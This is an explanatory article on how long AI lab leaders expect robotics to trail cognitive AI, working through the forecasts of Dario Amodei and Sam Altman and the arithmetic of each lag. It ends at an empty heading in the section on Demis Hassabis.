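# How long AI lab leaders say robotics will trail cognitive AI

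## What a claim about the robotics lag says

The robotics lag is the time between a milestone in cognitive AI and a milestone in robotics. Cognitive AI does work a person could do entirely through a computer, such as writing software, reviewing a contract or planning an experiment. Robotics covers work that needs a body. Since 2024 the heads of the leading AI laboratories have given dates for both, sometimes in the same interview. The gap between the two dates varies widely from speaker to speaker, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because their dates refer to different events.

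### Why the two kinds of work come apart

*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the company Physical Intelligence, compares solving a hard mathematics problem with washing a greasy pan. Language models can now solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Almost no adult could win that medal, yet the models can't write the answer down with a pencil or wash the pan, a task almost every adult can do. Physical Intelligence builds robot foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on many robots and tasks to turn images and instructions into movements.

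Skills that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa. Researchers call this mismatch Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals very good at seeing and moving, whereas abstract reasoning is recent, and people are probably not very good at it.

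Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, accepts part of this but finds age alone insufficient. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that the skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that selection kept working on it. Seeing and moving meet both conditions.

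Erdil also asks what evolution could have improved. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while recording a brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes, some 250,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to contain the finished network, but it can contain a good design and a good way of learning. Because frontier AI systems already use more data than any person ever sees, he infers that the brain has learning methods they lack.

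From this, Erdil predicts that research and software engineering will be automated early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late. The distinction is how much manual dexterity a job requires, not whether it is done in person. Teachers and pharmacists work in person, but their jobs require little dexterity. Erdil rightly calls the whole picture speculative.

Physical Intelligence attributes the difficulty to missing data. Language models learn from text, and nobody posts instructions for moving an arm around a dirty pan, because everyone knows how to do it but can't put it into words. The company tested its own model on household challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as turning a key in a lock and making a peanut butter sandwich. Most tasks took under nine hours of new training data, and the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. A standard vision-language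 model with no earlier robot training completed none of the tasks after the same extra training.

The company scored its own product, and a machine that fails about half the time isn't useful in a kitchen. Still, the comparison with the second model is some evidence that robot data helps. The two explanations also imply different lags. If robots lack data, the lag ends when somebody has collected enough, and one can at least try to estimate when that will be. If people have a better way of learning to move, the lag may last until somebody finds a comparable method, which is much harder to predict.

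Neither explanation proves that the paradox is a law. Its usual examples are tasks that AI researchers found interesting, which leaves out the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Object recognition was a standard example of a skill machines lacked until deep learning changed that in about 2012.

### AGI, powerful AI and general-purpose robots

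Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most or all abilities. Speakers differ on whether those abilities include physical skill, and a robotics lag counted from AGI can be completely different depending on which definition they use.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much paid work is physical, so whether a system without robots qualifies depends on how one reads "most". Google DeepMind's 2023 scale of AGI levels is based on non-physical tasks, according to a short survey of AGI definitions by METR, an organization that tests AI models.

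*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted domains, from mathematics to long-term memory. It is the most explicit about leaving out motor skills and touch, which it does in order to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test is at the other end. It requires a machine to enter an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee, which mathematical ability alone would not allow it to do. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists the test among proposed definitions of AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of how people talk about AGI, describes the habit of excluding physical tasks as puzzling, since they are no harder to specify than other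 tasks. It treats the choice as a judgment about which work counts as valuable.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, avoids the term. He considers "AGI" imprecise and loaded with science fiction, and in October 2024 he proposed "powerful AI" in its place, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His definition has several parts:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
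- It has every interface a remote worker has (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet) and uses them better than the most capable people.
- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new ones for itself.
- Its owner can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may hold them up. The copies can work separately or together.

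Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and added that such a system could take control of machines like self-driving cars and speed up robotics research.

The fourth item matters most here because it defines powerful AI as able to act in the physical world, but only as far as the available machines allow. Physical Intelligence ran into that limit with a dress shirt. Its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, a problem that a better controller could not have fixed. Powerful AI could therefore exist for years without a robot that can do the laundry, though it could also shorten that wait by designing a better gripper.

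A general-purpose robot is one that people can give many different physical tasks without re-engineering it for each. *Physical AI* (2026) sets a demanding version of this standard, called "Physical AGI", which requires a system to act effectively across tasks, surroundings and robot bodies, and to learn more when its existing knowledge falls short. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) grades generality on five levels modeled on those for self-driving cars. A third-level robot handles a wide range of task categories, but its skill carries over only partly to new conditions. The paper does not describe a robot as truly general-purpose until the fourth level, which requires dependable performance on a broad range of tasks the robot has never encountered. A fifth-level robot can handle nearly everything people need in daily life. A general-purpose robot does not have to be a humanoid, a robot with a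 roughly human shape, but many companies build humanoids because workplaces and tools already fit people.

Cognitive AI has advanced much further than robotics. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57% on a scale where 100% is AGI. Amodei recalled in early 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating an ordinary computer, had climbed from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. He also wrote in January 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. Laboratories have released stronger models since, so these figures are best treated as minimums for late 2026. Robotics has no comparable results. The 52% from Physical Intelligence dates from December 2025 and came after training on each task, and *Physical AI*, published in October 2026, still treats it as an open question whether the field can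 get beyond "a growing repertoire of predefined physical tasks".

### Reading a dated claim

To get a lag out of a forecast, one needs the speaker, the date of the statement, the cognitive milestone, the robotics milestone and the endpoint. The endpoint is the event that the date refers to: a research breakthrough, say, or a useful product, or large revenue, or a price below human labor. After that the method is subtraction:

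lag = year of the robotics milestone − year of the cognitive milestone

The date of the statement matters because speakers often say "in two or three years", which means 2027 or 2028 if said in 2025 and 2028 or 2029 if said in 2026. The original wording matters too, because news reports can leave out qualifications. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei's January essay argued powerful AI may arrive in as little as one to two years. The essay does say this, but the same sentence adds that powerful AI could be considerably further out.

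The endpoint of a forecast, meaning the milestone it predicts, causes the most confusion. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei discussed his 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. Many people took him to mean that companies would soon need 90% fewer software engineers. Amodei told Patel that the two are "worlds apart". In between, AI would write all the code, then do 90% of an engineer's whole job, then all of today's job, and even then engineers may find other things to do. He considers the original forecast correct, at least at Anthropic and some of its customers, but a critic who took it as a forecast about engineering jobs would consider it badly wrong.

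He similarly separated when powerful AI would exist from when it would bring in trillions of dollars. His hunch was that the technology would exist within one to two years, perhaps three. He was less sure about the revenue, which might take another year or two, or possibly as many as five. For robotics he suggested adding "another year or two". The lag this implies depends on whether he was adding it to the date the technology exists or the date the revenue arrives.

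An invented case shows how much can hang on this. In October 2026 the head of a laboratory says that AI will do any office job by 2028, and that home robots will follow. She has one consistent picture of how the robots will develop:

| Endpoint | What happens | Year | Lag after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | A laboratory robot cleans kitchens it has never seen | 2029 | 1 year |
| Sold product | Households can buy the robot | 2032 | 4 years |
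| Price below human labor | An hour of its work costs no more than an hour of a cleaner's | 2038 | 10 years |

Without changing her mind, a lab leader can give a lag of one year to a journalist who asks when robotics will be "solved", four years to an investor who asks about sales, and ten years to an economist who asks about wages. Likewise, two speakers whose estimates differ by nine years may have the same expectations.

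Moving the cognitive milestone has the same effect, and it can push the lag below zero. Suppose she reserves the word "AGI" for a system that makes major scientific discoveries unaided, and expects that in 2033. The breakthrough in robotics now comes four years before AGI, so its lag is −4 years. The lag is −1 year for the product and 5 years for the low price. Some definitions of AGI rule out a positive lag for particular skills. If AGI must pass Wozniak's coffee test, then a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen can't arrive after AGI.

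Many forecasts are given as ranges, which makes the lag harder to calculate. If cognitive AI arrives between 2027 and 2029 and the robot between 2029 and 2032, the lag could be anything from zero to five years if the two dates vary independently, but often they don't. A speaker who thinks advanced AI will solve robotics is in effect predicting the lag, so if the AI arrives three years late, the robot does too and the lag stays the same. Someone who thinks robotics depends on factories and hardware has no reason to move the robot's date when the AI is late.

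Most of these speakers also have a commercial interest in what they predict. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell access to models, so an early date for cognitive AI helps them, while a late date for robots does them little harm. Robot makers need customers and investors to believe their product dates. Elon Musk has a stake in both because his companies develop the Grok models and Tesla's Optimus humanoid. These interests don't make a forecast false, and they don't all favor early dates. Anthropic has to commit to data centers a year or two before it needs them, and Amodei told Patel that if the company bought enough capacity for its fastest projected growth and that growth came a year late, it would go bankrupt.

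## Dario Amodei and Anthropic: a year or two more

Dario Amodei gave his fullest forecast for robots in an interview with Patel on 13 February 2026. His hunch was that powerful AI was one to three years away, and he said he would "maybe tack on another year or two" for robotics.

Amodei was answering a question from Patel, who thinks the main defect of current models is that they don't get better at a job by doing it. Patel's video editors learn his tastes over months, whereas a model that does a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips has no good way to improve with him. He suspects the same defect holds robots back. A person can learn to teleoperate (remotely control) today's robot hardware, but current models can't operate it productively. Patel therefore asked whether powerful AI should solve robotics immediately if it can learn as people do.

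On this view, robot bodies are already good enough to be useful and only the controller is missing. Amodei agreed that powerful AI would transform robotics, but he disagreed about what that change depends on and didn't expect the industry to change at once.

### From general skill to working robots

Amodei's argument starts from the claim that models will learn to control robots, and he said it doesn't matter how. A model might learn as a human does, by working out how to use an unfamiliar robot. Developers could also train it on many video games, whose controls resemble a robot's, on many simulated robots, or on operating computer screens, and the skill might carry over. Or the model might learn to control the robot during a task, from the examples available to it.

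His confidence comes from the history of language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of fiction, and it didn't generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, though not very well. Amodei thinks the same change is happening in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Labs began with math contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. Robot control would be one more skill that a broadly trained model picks up.

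Once models have such skills, Amodei expects them to control robots better and to design them better than human engineers can. Design goes beyond Patel's question, but it matters because no controller could have fitted Physical Intelligence's gripper into a shirt sleeve. The robotics industry then has to grow. Amodei thinks it will bring in trillions of dollars, but will grow at the same "extremely fast, but not infinitely fast" pace he predicts for AI in general.

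Most of the forecast depends on the claim about general skill, which the comparison with GPT-2 only partly supports. GPT-2 learned from text that was already on the internet, but nobody has a comparable stock of robot movements, which is why Physical Intelligence blames missing data. Amodei's 2017 list of what makes AI improve includes the quantity and breadth of data. Games and simulators are an easy way to get both, so his route could work, but only if skills learned on a screen still work on physical objects such as a greasy pan.

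The evidence for the claim about growth comes from software. To show why adoption takes time, Amodei described a large company buying Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and managers have to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Individual programmers and start-ups adopt it many months sooner. A company buying warehouse robots would face all of these delays and would also have to wait for each robot to be built, a delay that software doesn't have. Amodei gave no separate estimate for it.

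### The brain and the body

In another interview from early 2026, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Amodei whether acting in the physical world is hard in some way that thinking isn't (machine transcript in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*). Amodei said no, because he considers both to be information problems. He compared piloting a robot to playing a more complex video game. As evidence, he said that Claude had helped plan and pilot a drive by a Mars rover.

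The rover is weak evidence for household robots. It moves slowly over ground its operators have already studied, and driving it doesn't involve picking up anything soft or slippery.

Amodei acknowledged that a robot's body is hard to get right. Someone has to design the physical machine, and a robot is riskier than a chatbot because it can crush a person, drop a baby or break the dishes. When Douthat raised the prospect of a robot butler within ten years, Amodei replied that it would take longer than genius-level AI, but only for practical reasons. He expected the robot's "brain" within the next couple of years, or the next few, but building the body and making sure it works safely might take longer.

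Patel thinks the hardware is usable but the controller is missing, and Amodei's view is almost the reverse. He expects the controller at about the same time as powerful AI, so nearly all of his lag is for hardware, safety and adoption. A year or two is very little time for that. He pointed to Waymo and Tesla cars as proof that automation of physical work is advancing even without powerful AI. But Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and in 2026 Amodei still described the world of self-driving cars as something we are "not that far from". He could fairly answer that Waymo's engineers didn't have powerful AI to help them. That answer is stronger for design than for safety testing, because a robot has to spend many hours among people before anyone can know how often it fails.

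### The arithmetic

Counting from February 2026, one to three years gives powerful AI between early 2027 and early 2029. Adding one year to the early date and two to the late one puts robotics between early 2028 and early 2031:

2027 + 1 = 2028, and 2029 + 2 = 2031

Amodei puts the lag at one to two years. He called his cognitive date "more like a 50/50 thing", so by his own odds there is about an even chance that the whole range of robotics dates shifts. He was much surer, at 90%, that powerful AI will arrive within ten years. Adding two years makes 2038 the latest robotics date that forecast supports, if he is right about the lag.

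Amodei did not make clear what he was adding the year or two to. He had just said that the robotics industry would earn trillions, after some diffusion, which suggests he meant revenue. But he gave the year or two in answer to his next question, whether robotics would "be revolutionized". He had used that word a moment earlier for better design and control, so he may have meant those technical improvements.

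The difference is considerable because Amodei also expects revenue from AI in general to trail the technology, by a year or two. He was skeptical that the lag would stretch to five.

| Starting point for the extra year or two | Starting date | Robotics date | Lag behind powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists | 2027–2029 | 2028–2031 | 1–2 years |
| AI earns trillions, one or two years later | 2028–2031 | 2029–2033 | 2–4 years |
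| AI earns trillions, five years later | 2032–2034 | 2033–2036 | 6–7 years |

Amodei's revenue prediction makes the later dates less likely. He found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, powerful AI arrives in 2028 with revenue in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions in 2030. If robotics takes a year or two more, it would bring in trillions in 2031 or 2032.

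He may also have meant both, that robots become capable and the industry reaches trillions in revenue within two years of powerful AI. This is the hardest version to believe, because at an illustrative price of $50,000 per robot, one trillion dollars in annual revenue would require selling 20 million robots a year. The most natural reading is that capable robots exist one or two years after powerful AI and the large revenue comes later. This fits what he told Douthat about the body and doesn't require factories to grow as fast as software sales.

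Patel also reminded Amodei of Anthropic's official forecast that systems able to match Nobel Prize winners and "interface with the physical world" will arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Powerful AI as Amodei defines it needs only existing machines, so this forecast does not set an earlier date for robotics.

### Physical work as a refuge

The length of the lag matters to anyone who loses an office job and hopes to do physical work instead. Amodei discussed these workers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a few weeks before he spoke to Patel. Workers displaced by machines have found other work before. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and as machines took over farming, people moved into factories and later into offices. If AI now does the office work, physical work looks like the next option.

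Amodei lists this objection to his warnings about unemployment, but he doubts it. Machines already do much of the physical labor in manufacturing and will soon do the driving. Powerful AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them. He thinks physical work may buy some time, which would be good, but worries that "it won't buy much". Even if robots never came, he adds, the disruption of cognitive work alone would be larger and faster than any before it.

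Amodei doesn't say how much time in the essay, but his other forecasts give numbers. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, or between 2026 and 2030. If capable robots arrive between 2028 and 2031, the two periods would overlap. A junior analyst who lost her job in 2028 and began a four-year apprenticeship as an electrician would qualify in 2032, a year after the latest date in his robotics range.

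A robot that can wire a house wouldn't necessarily put an electrician out of work, because it may cost far more than she does for many years. Amodei's forecast doesn't cover its price. He told Douthat that the trades will probably be safer in the short run. AI companies need many electricians and construction workers to build data centers, although the finished buildings need few people to run them. As AI does more of the intellectual work, the physical work that goes with it becomes more valuable. He expected this to hold only until robotics catches up, in "maybe just the slightly longer run".

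### What has changed since February

Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI surpassing humans at 'almost everything' is possible* (2026) reports that later the same month Amodei told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath it was "possible, maybe even likely" that AI would outdo people at almost everything, including in the physical world. This is more cautious than what he told Patel. He again said that AI could help design robots, and he described the change as gradual.

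Amodei counts the robotics date from powerful AI, so a change in the cognitive date should change the robotics date too. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, by which models improve regularly with more computing power and training, hold for only another year or two. That points to mid-2027 to mid-2028, well inside his February range. With the same lag, robotics would follow between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

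By September Amodei thought AI was advancing drastically faster than before the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. He wanted the industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make them safer. Adding that time to the February forecast would put powerful AI in 2028 to 2031 and robotics in 2029 to 2033.

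The lag might change, however. His proposal is aimed at frontier AI companies, so robot makers could keep collecting data and improving robot hands while those companies slowed down. If powerful AI then came two years late and robots only one, the lag would shrink. The acceleration he described, in which AI writes better AI, would bring powerful AI sooner and lengthen the lag unless it also sped up factories and safety tests.

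On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed training. In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of developers and governments, including whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong. A delay at one company doesn't necessarily change when the field reaches cognitive AI, because another laboratory could get there first. But it does make the timing partly a matter of policy, which a forecast based on technical trends can't capture.

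### A bad decade, or slow diffusion

In May 2025, two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, suggested the lag could be longer. They warned of a bad decade in which AI advances faster than robotics, with machines doing the thinking and employers valuing people mainly for physical labor.

The warning makes sense only if the lag is long. If robots were one or two years behind, most people would barely have changed jobs before robots could do the new work too. For a decade to go badly in this way, robots must remain worse or more expensive than people for most of it. If the decade began with powerful AI in 2027 to 2029, it would end in 2037 to 2039, eight or nine years after capable robots arrive in Amodei's basic forecast. Douglas and Bricken were describing a danger, not predicting it, so these dates show only what their scenario requires. They also disagree with Amodei,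 who thinks a delay would give workers a chance to adapt, whereas in their scenario the delay causes the harm.

Both could still be right about the technology. Amodei's date may refer to the first capable robots, while whether people are valued for their manual work for a decade depends on when robots become cheap and numerous. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks, which makes a long wait for cheap robots plausible.

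Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, also expects a delay between capability and use. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (September 2026), he predicted that the technology would keep improving very fast but that its diffusion would "likely be more challenging than people think". This put him between AI experts, who tend to expect rapid adoption, and more cautious economists.

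Clark was talking about AI in general and gave no date for robots. His view doesn't change Amodei's dates for capability, but it implies that revenue will come later. If ordinary AI software spreads more slowly than people think, the five-year delay that Amodei was skeptical of becomes more plausible. Robots are unlikely to spread any faster than software, since someone also has to manufacture, deliver and repair them.

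## Sam Altman and OpenAI: from 2027 to two or three years away

OpenAI worked on robots for several years before it released ChatGPT, but gave them up because other kinds of AI were improving faster. It started again in 2025. In June of that year Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. In July 2026 he reportedly expected robotics to break through with the public in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. The two dates refer to different events, so the later one doesn't necessarily mean he pushed back his forecast.

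### The robot hand

OpenAI's early robotics researchers relied on simulation, which made practice easy. In 2017 they released Roboschool, open-source software for controlling simulated robots, and announced a robot system that could learn a new task after seeing it done once. Their best-known result came in October 2019, when a five-fingered robot hand unscrambled a Rubik's Cube. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, the model that guided the hand had accumulated 13,000 years of experience, but the best version succeeded only 20% to 60% of the time. The hand could recover when its fingers were tied together or when it wore a leather glove.

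OpenAI decided to close its robotics team in October 2020, but the public only heard about it in July 2021. That month, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had decided "last October" to stop robotics research, shortly after Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who ran the team, mentioned on a podcast that he had disbanded it. Accounts of the closure therefore date it to either 2020 or 2021.

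Zaremba's explanation in Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?* was mostly about data. His team had expected to get very far with data that its robots generated. He now thought that pre-training, in which models such as GPT-3 learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, made a model smarter at a hundredth of the cost. Robots had no such data. He still believed in his team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it, but OpenAI wanted to build AGI and could make faster progress elsewhere.

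Zaremba also said robotics might become workable again if somebody found a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or if video models became as powerful as text models, because such a model would learn to handle objects much more easily. But video needs orders of magnitude more computing power than text, because a single word carries a lot of information in very few bits. A video model that powerful would probably be huge and hard to run fast enough to control a robot in real time. He preferred fields with one or two unsolved problems, and robotics had several.

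Altman's account of the hand differs from Zaremba's. In June 2025 he said on his brother Jack's podcast that it kept breaking and that the simulation didn't work properly, according to Lrytas' *„ChatGPT“ kūrėjas tikisi, kad po 5–10 metų gatvėse vaikštinės robotai* (2025). Both accounts could be true, since a hand that keeps breaking doesn't collect much data. Zaremba's account is the better guide to why the team closed, because he made the decision and explained it within a year.

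### Two dates in one month

In May 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that the world hadn't "really had the humanoid robots moment yet". Loreto (2025), in *Sam Altman on humanoid robots*, took him to mean that the world isn't ready for humanoid robots. But in the remarks she quotes, Altman describes an experience people haven't had, walking down a street and passing "like seven robots" busy with their own tasks, and he gives no date for it.

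In June, Altman listed three milestones a year apart in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog. He wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had already arrived in 2025, systems that can figure out novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. He is less confident about each milestone than about the one before, and gives 2027 only as a possible date for robots.

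The robotics milestone is also vague. Factory robots have done real-world tasks for decades, so Altman presumably meant robots that can do a wider range of them. He doesn't say how many tasks, how reliably, or at what price. On a generous reading, Physical Intelligence's robots met the description in December 2025, when they succeeded about half the time at household challenges. A stricter reading would require a robot to do enough useful work in an ordinary workplace to justify its cost.

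That same month, Altman said on his brother's podcast that he expected streets full of autonomous humanoids in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Within a few weeks, he had implied a lag as short as one year (from novel insights in 2026 to capable robots in 2027) and as long as ten (from agents in 2025 to streets full of humanoids in 2035). These estimates don't contradict each other, because they refer to different milestones.

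### The first million humanoids

The essay also describes how robots could speed up AI. People would build the first million humanoids "the old-fashioned way", in ordinary factories. Those robots would then run the whole supply chain, including mining and refining minerals, driving trucks and operating factories. They could build more robots, which could build chip plants and data centers. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall to nearly the cost of electricity as data center construction becomes automated.

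Amodei expects powerful AI to design and control better robots. Altman adds that robots would help AI too, by building the data centers that supply its computing power. If he is right, a long robotics lag would hold back cognitive AI, at least once people can't build data centers fast enough.

The loop needs far better robots than the 2027 milestone, which requires only machines that can do some real-world tasks. To sustain itself, the loop needs robots that can do practically all the work in the supply chain, including running mines. If robots did 90% of the labor and people did the rest, the same number of people could support ten times as much production, but any further growth would require hiring more people.

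Altman describes the loop as conditional and gives no date for the first million robots. He says robots that can build other robots "aren't that far off", but that is too vague to use in a calculation.

### Three dates from 2026

The July 2026 forecast comes from *Invest Like the Best*, a podcast that Colossus produces. According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, a newsletter summary of the interview, Altman expects robotics to have its ChatGPT moment in two to three years, or between mid-2028 and mid-2029. ChatGPT impressed people because they could try it themselves, and the robotics equivalent should let a person type a command and watch a robot do something hard, not just watch videos of robot tricks.

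This test is harder than a manufacturer's demonstration because strangers will ask for things the engineers didn't prepare for. But it doesn't require anyone to own a robot. The AI Corner adds that the person need not be in the same room, so a company could pass with a few machines in its own laboratory. The newsletter is paraphrasing Altman, so some details of the test may be its own.

In an interview TIME published on 26 August, Altman said that a system he would call AGI could exist inside OpenAI by the end of the year. Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* reports that he also committed the company to making humanoids. By mid-September he had told Fortune to expect "a cool demo in 2027" but no robots walking the streets "for a few years longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*.

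The AGI date is hard to reconcile with another of Altman's remarks. In July he reportedly named complex physical tasks as one of the gaps between current models and AGI. If AGI requires closing that gap, OpenAI would need to solve robot control by December 2026, before it had shown a robot. Yet around the time of the TIME interview, he told the Sources podcast that the shape of the robot mattered less than "really figuring out" its brain, so he evidently considers the brain unfinished. The simplest explanation is that the AGI he expects by the end of the year is cognitive AI, and that robot control will come later.

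### Did the date slip?

The table compares each robotics date with a cognitive milestone that Altman named in the same year. For his 2026 prediction about robots on the streets, "a few years" is assumed to mean three, counted from either the interview or the 2027 demo.

| Statement | Robotics endpoint | Robotics date | Cognitive milestone | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Robots that can do real-world tasks | 2027 | Agents, 2025 | 2 years |
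| June 2025 | Robots that can do real-world tasks | 2027 | Novel insights, 2026 | 1 year |
| June 2025 | Streets full of humanoids | 2030–2035 | Novel insights, 2026 | 4–9 years |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's first demo | 2027 | AGI inside OpenAI, end of 2026 | Up to 1 year |
| July 2026 | The public can try a robot | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | AGI inside OpenAI, end of 2026 | 1½–2½ years |
| September 2026 | Robots walking the streets | About 2029–2030 | AGI inside OpenAI, end of 2026 | About 3–4 years |

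Altman still has a forecast for 2027, but it is now for an OpenAI demo, which may be a smaller milestone than the one in his essay. A demo is much less than he first forecast if he meant robots in regular work, but the forecast hasn't changed if he meant the first convincing examples. The essay was also about the world in general, so another company could still make the original forecast come true.

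Altman's date for robots on the streets hasn't slipped either, and may have moved earlier. But in 2025 he described streets full of robots, while in 2026 he talked about when robots would start to appear there, which one would expect to happen sooner.

In 2025 Altman gave no date for the event he forecast in July 2026, so the July 2026 date can't show a delay. Most of the apparent slip comes from comparing forecasts of different events. His forecasts may still be receding, as forecasts for difficult technologies often do. He put the next big event in robotics about two years away in June 2025, and two or three years away a year later, but two remarks about different events are too few to establish a pattern.

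It is harder to tell whether Altman now expects AGI sooner. He wrote in the essay that humanity was close to digital superintelligence, but he gave no year for AGI, so there is no earlier date to compare with 2026. His cognitive milestone became much more ambitious, moving from agents and novel insights to AGI itself. If OpenAI has AGI by the end of 2026, a public robot moment in 2028 or 2029 would give a lag close to Amodei's one to two years.

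The forecast of a 2027 demo should be the easiest of these to check, but the demo won't show much about when robots will become useful. OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand was also an impressive demo, and the company decided to close its robotics team a year later.

### What the new team is building

OpenAI has been rebuilding its robotics team since January 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* traces the team to Aditya Ramesh's research program on world simulation, which also absorbed the staff of Sora, OpenAI's discontinued video app. This resembles the second route Zaremba described in 2021, in which a model first learns to understand video and then to move things.

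The company is trying his first route as well. By September 2025 it was advertising for people with experience in teleoperation and simulation, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI планирует сосредоточится на создании гуманоидных роботов* (2025), which summarizes a WIRED report. A year later Mossalgue found OpenAI looking for someone to run facilities where operators collect robot data. The job covers equipment failures and data quality, and involves several kinds of robot. Unlike in 2020, OpenAI seems willing to pay to create new data.

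OpenAI also wants to make its own hardware. Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* cites a Forbes count of 19 open robotics jobs in San Francisco, four of them for work on actuators, the motor units that move a robot's joints. Actuators can make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. One of the engineers would design them from the motor to the cooling and work with manufacturers on production versions. OpenAI wouldn't need that role if it only planned to put its models into other companies' robots. Its earlier partnerships included one with the humanoid maker Figure, which Figure ended in February 2025.

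One job advertisement from 2025 asked for experience designing systems for production runs of more than a million. This describes an applicant's background, not a production plan, though the figure happens to match the first million humanoids in Altman's essay. Forbes found that OpenAI had announced no prototype, delivery schedule, production target or manufacturing partner. *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026) reports that the number of vacancies had reached 27 by 20 October 2026, including some in large-scale hardware manufacturing.

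Altman wants to build robots for infrastructure before robots for homes. *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (Ticong, 2026) reports that when he advertised for engineers in May 2026, the short-term goal was robots that help skilled workers build infrastructure. The long-term goal was a personal robot for everyone, able to do anything its owner needs. Asked on the Sources podcast about a robot in every home, Altman said he didn't think that was the most important task to start with, and put infrastructure and manufacturing first, with homes to follow "someday" (*Sam Altman confirma que OpenAI creará un robot humanoide*, Infobae, 2026, in Spanish).

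This order makes sense for a company that needs data centers, and it fits the loop in the essay. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week* summarizes another interview, in which Altman called it a "nightmare scenario" for AI to have to ask people to move a table for it. He would rather have factories of robots that can switch to making whatever is needed.

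OpenAI's first robots are therefore supposed to help workers such as electricians, whom Amodei thought would be safest in the short run. At first, a robot that carries and holds things might let an electrician finish more work in a day. Altman's dates don't cover when a robot could do the wiring alone.

The robotics program also depends on OpenAI's priorities. In July 2026 Altman said that Sora would have been a very successful business, but that OpenAI had closed it to free computing power for coding. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) compares this to OpenAI's decision to end its robotics work after GPT-3. If OpenAI needs the computing power for coding or AI research again, the robots could be late for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to build.

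## Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind: a robotics breakthrough before AGI

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, expects a robotics breakthrough before AGI. In January 2026 he thought the breakthrough was 18 months to two years away and AGI five to ten years away. His lag is therefore negative, unlike those of Amodei and Altman, who expect robots to come second. This order depends heavily on his definitions, because he sets a very high bar for AGI and a fairly low one for the breakthrough.

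### The dates

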